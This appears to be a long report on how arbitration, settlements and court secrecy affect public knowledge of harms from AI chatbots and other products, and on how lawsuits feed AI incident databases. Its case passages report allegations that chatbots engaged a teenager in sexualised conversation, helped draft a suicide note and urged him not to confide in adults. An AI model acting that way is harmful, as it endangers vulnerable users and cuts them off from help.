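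Judges disagree about confidentiality terms in arbitration clauses. Horton cites *Ting v. AT&T* (2003), in which the Ninth Circuit found one unconscionable because AT&T took part in every case and could learn from each, while its customers could not learn from one another. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted a similar term in 2004 and regarded the customers' objection as partly an attack on arbitration itself. Justice Scalia's remark in *Concepcion* that parties may choose confidentiality makes the Fifth Circuit's view easier to defend today. SpaceXSI holds its fallback arbitrations in Texas, where a user would find it harder to challenge such a term.

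The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal law, voids terms in standard contracts that stop customers from reviewing a product. A Grok user could therefore probably write that Grok gave her dangerous advice, though perhaps not that she had taken the company to arbitration over it.

A settlement can silence someone more effectively, because the claimant accepts the terms individually, usually in return for money. The 2016 act doesn't apply to these settlements because it covers only standard contracts. Some settlements hide only the amount, which does the public little harm. Others forbid the claimant to discuss the facts or require the return of documents, which can keep a dangerous defect out of the news. A few states restrict such terms. Florida voids contract terms that conceal a "public hazard", including a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. A chatbot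 might qualify, but the law dates from 1990 and its drafters are unlikely to have had chatbots in mind.

These limits and loopholes apply to settlements in both court and arbitration. But when a claimant agrees to stop talking, the public can usually already read more about a court case than about an arbitration.

### California's case tables

Section 1281.96 of California's Code of Civil Procedure is the main American law requiring arbitration providers to publish information about their cases. The California Legislature's *2015 California Code* (2015) requires every private company that administers consumer arbitrations to publish a cumulative report at least quarterly, covering the previous five years. The law also covers employment disputes. JAMS publishes its report as a spreadsheet on its *Consumer Case Information* page, which also mentions similar laws in other states.

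Each case takes up one row. The table below lists the main fields, with invented entries that assume the man with the two medicines won an arbitration against OpenAI.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Basis for the arbitration | Clause agreed before the dispute, naming NAM |
| Company and its role | OpenAI, responding party |
| Nature of the dispute | Personal injury |
| Who won | Consumer |
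| Company's earlier cases with this provider | 12 arbitrations, no mediations |
| Consumer's lawyer | Name and law firm |
| Dates | Demand, appointment of the arbitrator, outcome |
| How the case ended | Award after a video hearing |
| Amounts and other relief | $60,000 claimed, $18,000 awarded, no lawyers' fees, no orders |
| Arbitrator | Name, total fee, each side's share and any waiver |

Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm's guide for employers, highlights several of the same fields, including the company's identity, its past use of the provider, and the names of the consumer's lawyer and the arbitrator. California's *SB 707* (2020) added a requirement that providers report the demographics of their arbitrators as a group.

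The invented row would show that OpenAI lost a personal-injury case and had to pay $18,000. It would not show that the case involved medicines, or even a chatbot, and it would leave out the model's name, its answer, the evidence and the arbitrator's reasons. The law sorts disputes into a dozen or so broad types, one of which is "telecommunications, including software and Internet usage". An arbitration provider could put a case about a wrong answer on drugs and a case about a child's self-harm under that same heading. If the man had settled, the row would show the settlement but not the amount.

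The tables can still be useful as an early warning. If 40 personal-injury claims against one AI company appeared in a single quarter, a reporter or regulator would have good reason to ask questions, and could find the names of the claimants' lawyers in the table. A patient reader might also identify the company in one of the AAA's anonymous awards by matching the arbitrator, date and amount to a row in the AAA's table.

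Anyone looking for cases against an AI company has to check the right arbitration provider's table. Disputes with ChatGPT users would appear in NAM's table, and disputes under Grok's 2025 terms or its current fallback clause would appear in the AAA's. But the JAMS report covers only completed cases, and very few people file at all, so a short list of cases against a company would be poor evidence that its product is safe. Entries also disappear after five years, so anyone studying a longer period has to save copies.

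The quality of the data depends on the providers. When California rewrote the section in 2014, the California Legislature's *AB802* stated the Legislature's intent that providers comply with all their obligations, which suggests that some had not. Chandrasekher and Horton still found missing entries, and NAM offered no download, although the law calls for a format that people can search and sort with ordinary software. These gaps matter more to a researcher comparing thousands of cases than to someone looking up one company.

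### How an award can reach a court file

An award by itself does not force anyone to pay. If the losing side refuses, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment the court can enforce. The loser can ask the court to set the award aside on the narrow grounds in the Federal Arbitration Act. The AAA, JAMS and NAM treat parties who use their rules as having agreed that a court may enter such a judgment.

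Under the Act, a party seeking confirmation must give the court clerk the arbitration agreement and the award. Both become part of the public court file unless the judge seals them. Judges are often reluctant to seal documents when the only reason is that the parties agreed to confidentiality. SpaceXSI would probably ask to file the award under seal, and the user would have to decide whether to oppose the request.

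The awards that surface this way are not a representative sample. If a company loses $18,000 to an injured user and pays, the user has no reason to go to court, so a company that wants to hide an embarrassing award has an incentive to pay quickly. When a claimant loses, the company may have nothing to enforce, and the claimant has few grounds for a challenge. Since a U.S. Supreme Court ruling in 2022, many requests to enforce or challenge awards have had to go to state courts, where files are often harder to search.

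An award may also explain little. NAM requires emergency arbitrators, who rule on urgent requests before the main arbitrator is appointed, to give reasons, but it does not require reasons for final awards. A confirmed NAM award might therefore contain little more than the parties' names and a sum of money. Under the AAA and JAMS rules, the parties cannot call the arbitrator as a witness to explain an award.

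Outsiders learned that A.F. had won the arbitration when she used her award to restart the lawsuit against Character Technologies. But accounts of why she won still differ. A published award with reasons would have settled the question, and other families could have learned from it whether they could make the same argument.

### What courts also keep from the public

Even in a lawsuit, a company can keep files from the public. Before discovery begins, the two sides commonly agree on a protective order, which lets each side mark documents as confidential and limits who may read them. A federal judge needs only "good cause" to approve one. The plaintiff's lawyers may then read hundreds of emails about a dangerous model but be barred from showing them to a reporter or, in many cases, to another injured user's lawyer.

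Secrecy is harder to keep once a party files a document with the court. The public has a presumed right to read court records, so a judge should have a better reason to seal a document than the parties' wish for privacy. In the Ninth Circuit, a party that wants to seal evidence attached to a motion about the merits must show "compelling reasons", such as a real trade secret. But judges are busy, and if both sides want secrecy, there may be nobody in court to argue for public access. News organisations sometimes intervene to do so, but only if they know the case exists.

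Companies can also settle before trial, the most revealing stage. In June 2026, YouTube and its parent company, Google, reached a confidential settlement in a test case about harm from social media, a month before the trial was due to start in Los Angeles (Patton (2026), in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). The public lost the chance to hear YouTube's witnesses questioned in that trial, much as it would have in arbitration.

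In a more worrying case, the parents of a young woman killed in a crash sued General Motors in Georgia and found evidence that GM had changed a faulty ignition switch without changing the part number. GM settled with them confidentially in September 2013 and did not start recalling the cars until February 2014. Discovery in a public court had helped expose the defect, but other drivers did not benefit straight away.

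### The settlement with Character.AI and Google

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to young people. The first was by Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. The other four were in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The parties disclosed in court filings that they had a "mediated settlement in principle", which still needed final terms and court approval (AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026).

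The companies did not disclose what they would pay or whether they had promised to change the product. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the filings contained no admission of liability and that lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment. Nearly a week later, Character.AI and the families' law firm issued a joint statement promising to work together on youth safety. The families would "continue their education and advocacy efforts", so the settlement apparently did not silence them completely.

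Garcia sued in October 2024. The settlement came more than a year later, and everything already in the court files stayed there. Reporters could describe the sexualised conversations that Garcia alleged between Sewell and a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, the messages he exchanged with it just before he died, and A.F.'s allegations about her son. Because several complaints described similar failures, readers could look for a pattern without waiting for a verdict.

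The complaints also argued that Google shared responsibility. The families alleged that Character.AI's founders developed the underlying technology while working on Google's LaMDA language model, then left after Google refused to release their chatbot. Google later rehired them and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Whether Google should be held liable for a product that another company sold remains undecided, but lawyers in later cases can study the argument and improve it.

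In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design and was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Other families can cite her ruling, which they could not have done with a private arbitration award.

If all five families had gone to arbitration from the start and settled there, a provider's table might have contained five rows, each with Character Technologies' name, a broad category and the word "settlement". The families could still have spoken publicly, as A.F. did to the Senate, but journalists would have had less to check their accounts against and would have faced more legal risk. In most states, a reporter who accurately describes a court filing has strong protection against a defamation claim, even if the allegation turns out to be false. That protection is usually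 much weaker when the reporter describes a private arbitration demand.

The case files also detail what the families say happened, but Character.AI never had to answer those allegations at trial, and the settlement ended the families' chance to obtain and file more internal evidence. Readers of the files may still not know what the company's own tests had shown.

Character Technologies has since created another public record by filing for bankruptcy. Its Chapter 11 filing on October 12, 2026 lets it keep operating while a court oversees its debts, and it plans to sell itself (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The company attributed its financial trouble partly to "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A standard bankruptcy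 form also requires a company to list its legal proceedings from the previous year, including arbitrations and mediations. Bankruptcy can therefore reveal disputes that a confidentiality clause was meant to hide, but only once the company is in serious trouble.

### How much secrecy comes from arbitration itself

Arbitration affects disclosure most when someone files a claim. A court complaint puts the company, the product and the alleged harm on record before the parties can agree to keep them confidential. An arbitration demand gives the same information only to the company and the arbitration provider, and the public may eventually get one row in a table. Since most cases settle, the complaint is often the main record the public loses. The next largest loss is the judge's written rulings, from which other companies and victims learn how the law applies to a new technology.

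Arbitration accounts for much less of the secrecy around internal documents, because protective orders would keep most of them secret in court too, and few lawsuits last long enough for the rest to come out. Settlement terms are as secret in court as in arbitration, except that in court a judge has to approve class action settlements and often settlements of children's claims. If a company pays an injured user before anyone files a claim, the public learns equally little under either system.

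On the narrow question of how often companies win, California's rules make arbitration more open than litigation. Courts publish no standard table showing the company, the lawyer, the amount claimed and the outcome of every consumer case.

Companies and arbitration providers could remove some of the secrecy in arbitration without giving up private hearings. SpaceXSI could delete its ban on revealing that a case exists, and NAM could make clear that its confidentiality rule does not bind the parties. Providers could publish awards with reasons and the company's name while protecting the customer's identity and genuine trade secrets. Engineers and other injured users could then read what went wrong, while the customer would still have an informal hearing and the company would still avoid a jury.

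## Mass arbitration and how companies responded

Class-action waivers require customers to bring their claims one at a time. Around 2018, a few law firms began filing thousands of individual arbitration demands for customers. Companies usually pay most of the fees in consumer arbitration, so each demand in a mass arbitration adds to what the company owes, whether or not the claim has merit.

### What 1,000 claims cost

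Suppose 1,000 ChatGPT users file demands over the same privacy complaint, each asking for $500, and that OpenAI's terms contain no special rule for mass filings. Under NAM's *Consumer Fee Schedule* (2026), in force since July 1, OpenAI would owe $300 per claim at filing, $525 when NAM starts assembling a panel of possible arbitrators, and another $525 one month before the hearing. That comes to $1.35 million before any arbitrator hears evidence. The users would owe $100 each, which their lawyers would normally advance.

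OpenAI would also pay the arbitrators $630 an hour. At five hours a case, that adds $3.15 million. Winning all 1,000 cases would cost OpenAI $4.5 million plus its own lawyers' fees, while paying every user in full would cost $500,000.

### Amazon and the Alexa recordings

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, listens for a "wake word" and then records what follows. In 2019 journalists reported that Amazon was storing these recordings. Users filed proposed class actions under laws that forbid recording people without their consent, and Amazon successfully argued that the claims belonged in arbitration.

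Starting in early 2020, the Chicago firm Keller Lenkner and others filed more than 75,000 individual arbitration demands against Amazon, according to Fox Business' *Amazon faced 75,000 arbitration demands. Now it says: fine, sue us*. Amazon's policies made it responsible for the filing fees, which lawyers involved put at tens of millions of dollars.

In May 2021 Amazon dropped arbitration from its terms without announcing it. It replaced about 350 words on arbitration with two sentences sending disputes to courts near its headquarters in Washington State. Amazon would not comment on the change. It maintained that its Echo speakers record only when in use and that customers can delete the recordings. It also said that some of the arbitration claims had ended in its favour or been withdrawn, but it is much less clear how the others ended.

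The lawsuits that followed are easier to trace. Keller Lenkner, now called Keller Postman, brought an antitrust case against Amazon. The main case about the recordings, *Garner v. Amazon*, began in Seattle in 2021. In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik allowed it to proceed as a nationwide class action, according to Biometric Update's *Alexa, sue Amazon*.

Lasnik's next major ruling, *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026), contains figures on "false wakes" that an outsider could hardly have obtained otherwise. In a false wake, Alexa mistakes another sound for the wake word and records a conversation not meant for it. A device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, and wrongly wakes about once in a million decisions. The plaintiffs' evidence suggested one to three false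 wakes per device per month, and hundreds of millions since Alexa's launch. About one recording in 100 came from a false wake. Internally, Amazon described false wakes as "exceedingly rare", but in public it avoided calling them even "very rare" because most people would eventually experience one.

The users have had less success. Lasnik dismissed the consumer-protection claim on March 31, 2026, partly because Amazon had told customers that false wakes happen. He assumed for the purposes of the motion that Amazon had not kept its promise to delete recordings on request, but none of the named plaintiffs had tried to delete any. Three people who lived with a device that someone else had registered can continue with individual wiretapping claims. The users asked Lasnik in April to reinstate the class claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com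 Inc et al*. A federal judge in Illinois has certified a class of 1.2 million Alexa users over the collection of voice data, according to the law firm Duane Morris's *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025).

Without the 75,000 arbitration demands, Amazon might well have kept its clause, and the error rates would probably have stayed inside the company. The demands made a public lawsuit possible, and the figures came out through discovery and open court filings nearly five years after Amazon dropped the clause.

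### Valve's change of mind

Valve, which runs the computer-game store Steam, had only two arbitrations with customers between 2017 and 2022 and won both, according to *Valve Removes Mandatory Arbitration from Steam Subscriber Agreement*. In early 2023 a law firm used social media to recruit more than 50,000 Steam users for antitrust claims (UBC Video Game Law's *The End of Steam's Arbitration Agreement*). Valve sued another firm, Zaiger, over its plans for a mass arbitration, but a federal judge in Washington dismissed the suit in August 2024 for lack of jurisdiction.

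Valve soon removed both the arbitration clause and the class-action waiver. It did not tell its customers why, but it explained in a court filing that an arbitrator had found the clause unenforceable, as reported in Game File's *Valve tells judge, not the public, why it dropped Steam's forced arbitration*.

Valve then went to court to stop hundreds of gamers from arbitrating further. In June 2026 the gamers asked the judge to throw out Valve's suit, arguing that the judge had already rejected the company's main point about its new terms (Riley, 2026, *Valve Gamers Queue Up Bid To Beat Antitrust Arbitration Fight*). This litigation is public, but it is mostly about where the claims should be heard, so it reveals less about Valve's conduct than *Garner* does about Alexa.

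Few large companies have followed Amazon and Valve in moving disputes from arbitration to court. Adam Zimmerman, a law professor quoted by Fox Business, predicted this in 2021. A company usually risks more in court, because a class action covers even people who have never heard of it, while lawyers in a mass arbitration have to sign up every client.

### How companies and providers cut the bill

Some companies first tried to avoid paying arbitration fees. When more than 5,000 drivers for the delivery app DoorDash filed arbitration demands in 2019, the company balked at the fees and tried to settle through a class action instead. Judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate, writing, "This hypocrisy will not be blessed." DoorDash later agreed to pay $85 million to settle with 35,000 drivers, or about $2,400 each before any lawyers' fees.

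A company that refuses to pay arbitration fees now has a better chance in federal court. In September 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reversed an order that X, formerly Twitter, pay more than $10 million in fees for a mass arbitration by workers. National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025) explains that the court left disputes about fees to the arbitrators. The AAA, an arbitration provider, may still refuse to handle future consumer cases involving a company that does not pay.

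Arbitration providers have also changed their fees. Since January 2024, a company facing a mass arbitration at the AAA has paid a flat $8,125 to start, which covers the appointment of a "process arbitrator" who can decide whether the lawyers filed the claims properly before the larger fees fall due. The law firm Goodwin (2024) calculated that a company facing 10,000 cases would pay $5.875 million under the new rules before it could contest the merits. Under the old rules, it had to pay $15.375 million before it could contest even procedural matters.

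The American Arbitration Association's change postpones much of what a company pays. Under its *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026), a company facing 75,000 demands, as Amazon did, would first pay $8,125. If every claim went ahead separately, it would owe about $7.9 million in case fees and at least $33.75 million for appointing arbitrators before any hearing.

Companies can also require claimants to take extra steps before filing. During the informal talks that OpenAI requires, either side can call for an individual settlement conference, so a law firm with 1,000 clients might have to prepare for 1,000 conferences. These steps can screen out fake claimants and resolve simple complaints. They also make small claims more expensive to bring, which may be one reason companies require them.

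Other companies use test cases, also called bellwethers. A few claims go first, the others wait, and both sides use the results to negotiate a settlement. Federal judges in California upheld such terms in at least two 2025 cases, although a higher standard may be emerging. In *Rios v. HRB Digital*, the judge criticised a clause that gave waiting claimants no way to leave the process if the delay became unreasonable.

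An arbitration provider can also combine the claims. JAMS merged more than 100,000 video-privacy claims against an entertainment company into one arbitration. Separate filing fees could have exceeded $12 million. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused a claimant's request for an individual case, reasoning that a ban on class actions does not necessarily ban consolidation. Consolidation can thus benefit companies that once insisted on separate claims.

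### What batching would save OpenAI

OpenAI's batching term applies when at least 25 similar claims are filed within 90 days, so the 1,000 privacy claims would form 20 batches of 50, each with one set of fees. The table uses NAM's current rates and assumes that an arbitrator spends five hours on a separate case and 40 on a batch.

| OpenAI's costs | 1,000 separate cases | 20 batches |
|---|---|---|
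| Filing, at $300 | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| Panel preparation, at $525 | $525,000 | $10,500 |
| Final administrative fee, at $525 | $525,000 | $10,500 |
| Arbitrators' time, at $630 an hour | $3,150,000 | $504,000 |
| Total | $4,500,000 | $531,000 |

Batching would cut OpenAI's costs before the hearings from $1.35 million to $27,000 if NAM charged every fee per batch. NAM might not do so, because it reserves the right to decide which fees apply when a contract departs from its fee schedule. If it charged the filing fee for every claim and the other fees per batch, OpenAI would owe $321,000 before the hearings.

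A smaller group of claims could cost OpenAI more. NAM charges a company $2,280 in administrative fees for an ordinary case with a hearing, so 24 separate claims would cost OpenAI $54,720, twice as much as 1,000 claims in batches. Lawyers could stay below the threshold by filing a few claims at a time, but NAM could still apply its lower mass-filing fees to later claims once the total reached 25, because its own definition of a mass filing has no 90-day limit.

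OpenAI also remains exposed to the cost of mass arbitration if the batching term fails, because its terms send any claimant for whom the term is invalid back to individual arbitration with a full set of fees.

### *Heckman v. Live Nation*

In October 2024, the Ninth Circuit set a limit on rules for mass arbitration. Ticket buyers had accused Live Nation and its subsidiary Ticketmaster of using their market power to overcharge. Facing possible mass arbitration, the companies had replaced JAMS in their terms with New Era ADR, a new provider that had special procedures for large groups of claims.

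Under New Era's rules, an arbitrator would decide three test cases and then apply the results to the other claims. Those rulings could bind customers who had no chance to take part in the test cases. The rules also sharply restricted discovery and, in practice, gave customers a narrower right of appeal than the companies had. The Ninth Circuit held that the delegation clause and the arbitration agreement as a whole were unconscionable, so the customers could stay in court.

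The court also held that the Federal Arbitration Act does not protect this form of mass arbitration at all, because it is so unlike the individual procedure that the Supreme Court described in *Concepcion*. This second reason could matter more than the first, because a company that redesigns arbitration to handle thousands of claims may lose the federal protection that made its class-action waiver enforceable.

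At a June 2026 hearing about refunds for a cancelled festival, a Ninth Circuit judge said she was disturbed to see a "blatantly unlawful provision" in Live Nation's terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judge Pans Live Nation's 'Unlawful' Arbitration Terms*.

*Heckman* is probably a weaker argument against OpenAI because OpenAI's terms do not make one batch wait for another or apply one batch's result to the rest, and they let new users opt out of arbitration. But the law on batching is unsettled. Mealey's *Judge Won't Reconsider Sending Class Claims Over Flawed Audio App To Arbitration* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Los Angeles sent claims against an audio company to arbitration, then in June 2026 declined to let the plaintiffs appeal immediately on whether batch clauses are unconscionable.

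### The consumers' case against the AAA

Companies choose the arbitration provider when they write their terms, so providers have an incentive to keep companies satisfied. This incentive is central to *Stephens v. American Arbitration Association*, a proposed class action that four consumers filed in Arizona in 2025. Their contracts named the AAA as the only place to resolve disputes. They allege that the AAA monopolises consumer arbitration by offering companies favourable rules and results, biased arbitrators, and prices that it keeps below the market rate by underpaying arbitrators (Public Citizen's *Consumers' antitrust and unfair competition suit against AAA to go ahead*).

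On March 31, 2026, the judge allowed the case to continue. The AAA had said it disputed having monopoly power, but Public Citizen's *Federal court denies AAA's motion to dismiss claim* quotes the judge as observing that its briefs went no further on that point. In April the AAA asked for reconsideration, warning of "massive risks" to millions of consumer contracts (Varona, 2026, *Arbitration Assoc. Says Monopoly Suit Poses 'Massive Risks'*). In November it again asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into (Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*).

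The consumers have not yet proved any of their claims, but if the case reaches discovery, it could reveal how the AAA competes for companies' business, which the case tables in California do not show.

### Who are the claimants?

Businesses complain that lawyers file claims without checking them. *Private Power, Public Harm* (McTigue and Slawe, 2025), a report for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes demands on behalf of minors, dead people, fictitious people and people who had never dealt with the company. Some claimants thought they had joined a class settlement or had simply clicked on an advertisement for "free money". Some lawyers' contracts let them take up to 70 percent of a client's recovery.

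McTigue and Slawe are defence lawyers writing for a business lobby, and the examples do not show how common such claims are. But the AAA took the problem seriously enough to require lawyers to affirm that the information in each claim is correct to the best of their knowledge. The number of demands is also an uncertain measure of harm. The 75,000 demands against Amazon are good evidence that law firms recruited many Alexa users, but not that Alexa secretly recorded 75,000 people.

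Travis Lenkner, whose firm filed most of the Amazon claims, gave the opposing view in 2021. He argued that companies had expected arbitration clauses to free them from liability and were now "seeing exactly what they bargained for". A company that demands individual arbitration is in a weak position to object to the number of customers who accept, but it can still object to false claims.

### Mostly settlements

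The AAA received 92 mass arbitrations in 2024, with about 280,000 claims. National Law Review reports that of the consumer cases in mass arbitrations that closed that year, 1 percent ended in an award, 59 percent settled, and 30 percent ended in dismissal. In the first half of 2025 the AAA closed 26 more mass arbitrations, involving at least 37,648 claimants, and none ended in a dismissal on the merits.

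Defence lawyers infer from these figures that claimants' firms never intend to prove their cases, but the figures are equally consistent with companies paying to avoid a ruling they expect to lose. Either way, mass arbitration pushes companies to settle much more than it informs the public. The settlements are normally confidential and few cases reach a reasoned award, so the public may learn little beyond what is in California's case tables.

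The public learns more when pressure from mass arbitration pushes a dispute back into court, as it did with Alexa. Cheaper mass arbitration makes that less likely, because a company that can batch 1,000 claims has less reason to drop its arbitration clause.

### Mass claims against AI developers

No mass arbitration against a developer of AI models appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. One could be under way without outsiders knowing, especially during the informal talks that come before filing. Lawyers are already looking for clients, and ClassActionU's marketing page *AI and Data Use* promotes mass arbitration to people worried about how AI companies use their data.

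Privacy claims suit mass arbitration because thousands of users can make nearly identical allegations and some laws set a fixed payment for each violation. In May 2026 a ChatGPT user filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting third parties collect users' searches. Frankfurt Kurnit puts the possible damages at $5,000 per violation. If OpenAI moved that dispute to arbitration and 1,000 users filed similar claims there, they could together seek at least $5 million. Batching would reduce the fees but not the damages, although OpenAI would probably invoke its $100 liability cap.

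Injuries from a chatbot's advice are harder to combine. The man with the two medicines would have a different medical history and a different conversation with the chatbot from the next patient, and perhaps a different version of the model. A law firm could not reuse his demand for 1,000 other clients, so mass arbitration is more likely to pressure AI companies over data collection and billing than over dangerous answers.

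## How lawsuits feed AI incident databases

A researcher who wants to know how often chatbots give dangerous answers will probably start with an incident database, a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The main ones include the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the AIAAIC Repository. All four rely on published information. Filing a lawsuit is one way to publish it, and the two best-known deaths linked to chatbots entered the databases this way.

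### Where the entries come from

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to include. According to its own history, the project gathered early cases by searching Google and opening promising links on the first three pages of results.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Before creating an entry, editors must identify a specific event, an AI system, a causal link between the two, and a real or narrowly avoided harm. They also need at least one adequate source, preferably a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's disclosure. Independent journalism is their second choice. They accept a first-hand social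 media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

The editors check that the sources support the entry, but they do not investigate whether an allegation is true. They use words such as "allegedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit, and keep them if the case settles without an admission. If someone sues over an event already in the database, the lawsuit becomes another report under the existing entry.

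The database had just over 750 incidents when its editors wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached 1,618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has automated its monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's models then pick out the events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could, and write a title and summary for each. The OECD does not verify the articles. It plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and submissions from the public, but for now the monitor includes only cases reported in the news. In September 2026 it listed about 17,000 incidents and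 hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database, partly because the monitor includes events that harmed nobody.

The MIT tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of risk and severity, and covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?* Severity is hard to judge even for people. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best models did at least as well as the experts. But because the tracker collects no cases of its own, better sorting cannot add the cases that nobody reported. *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report have both used the tracker's results, so these gaps affect them too.

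AIAAIC, an independent project started in 2019, covers controversies about AI and algorithms as well as harms. It takes suggestions from the public and bases its entries on published sources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed incident collections and found only two organisations actively gathering AI incidents from citizens' reports.

### Why a private arbitration leaves no entry

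Suppose the man who followed a chatbot's advice on his medicines takes OpenAI to arbitration and wins. His demand, the chat log, the experts' testimony and the award all stay with the arbitration provider. The OECD's software finds no news article, and the AI Incident Database's editors have no document to cite. They might find his case in California's published tables, but a row that lists only "personal injury" and a sum of money would fail their test because it doesn't identify the event or AI's part in it. The case would also be missing from the MIT tracker, which draws on the database.

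The man can still provide a public source himself by posting his chat log or talking to a newspaper, unless a settlement or a clause like SpaceXSI's forbids it. If he asks a court to confirm the award, the court file could also serve as a source. But each of these takes an extra step that many people with a painful medical history would rather not take. If he could sue in court, filing the case would create the kind of source the editors prefer, even if no reporter took an interest.

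### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III died on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned of his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot only after he died, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The case became widely known nearly eight months later, in the week of October 22, when Garcia filed her complaint and The New York Times' *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024) described his last day.

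The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826* lists 38 reports about his death, starting with the complaint. At least 31 of the other 37 mention the lawsuit in their title or opening lines. Without the lawsuit, some of these outlets might still have interviewed Garcia, but probably not all in the same few days.

In the 93-page *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), Garcia made public private chat messages and details of her family's experience. She also alleged that the product's makers had designed the characters to seem human, failed to warn parents, and marketed the app as suitable for children under 13 until about August 2024. Her account of events inside Google was less new, because she had no access to the company's files when she sued. To support her claim that Google had turned down the founders' chatbot over safety concerns, she cited articles from 2022 and 2023 in *The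 Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, and she connected the internal warnings they had reported to a child's death.

The case later revealed the existence of messages that journalists had not found. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that her son had made further statements in the minutes before he died (Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). Her lawyers had read the messages and referred to them in a court filing that month, but Garcia had not been allowed to see them because Character Technologies claimed them as trade secrets. People outside the case therefore know that the messages exist but not what they contain.

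Garcia's lawyers, who represent families suing technology companies, later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these companies use arbitration to hide harms caused by their designs. The dispute over Sewell's messages shows that a company can also withhold evidence in court, but Garcia could complain about it publicly, in a case that senators and reporters could look up.

The judge's May 2025 ruling on the motion to dismiss added legal reasoning but no findings of fact. After the January 2026 settlement, the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The database's editors still write that the chatbot "allegedly" influenced the teenager.

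Some complaints also contain original research. A.F.'s lawyers tested Character.AI's chatbots against the company's terms of service and devoted about eight pages of her complaint to the failures they found. Anyone can repeat such tests, so they are more useful to a safety researcher than a general claim that the product is defective.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, and his family then found thousands of pages of his conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, and the AI Incident Database's editors added the case the same day (*Incident 1192*, 2025).

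The first report in that entry is The New York Times article *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025). Its reporter, Kashmir Hill, was the first to report on the complaint, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims*. In the complaint, the parents described months of their son's conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that it had helped him draft a suicide note and urged him not to talk to adults about how he felt.

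In an amended complaint, the parents alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened ChatGPT's rules for discussing suicide in the year before Adam's death, as reported in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Loosened Suicide-Talk Rules Before Teen's Death, Lawsuit Alleges* (2025). OpenAI publishes guidance on how its models should behave, so lawyers can compare some of its rules over time without waiting for discovery. The entry's eight reports include a response from OpenAI and a later *New York Times* investigation into how the company handled users who lost touch with reality. That investigation covers many more people than the Raine family. None of the eight reports is a court ruling or a document obtained in discovery.

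The OECD's monitor has at least three records of Adam's death. *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) dates from the day after his parents sued. *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) followed in November, when OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help. *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) appeared in April, when his mother was campaigning for new legislation.

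These duplicates are a known weakness. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. Another model is supposed to merge similar records, but it evidently missed these. A lawsuit is especially likely to produce duplicates because it makes news several times over months or years. Dates can also be misleading. The monitor's record of Sewell's death, OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), is dated November 2024, about eight months after he died, while the AI Incident Database uses the date of the death.

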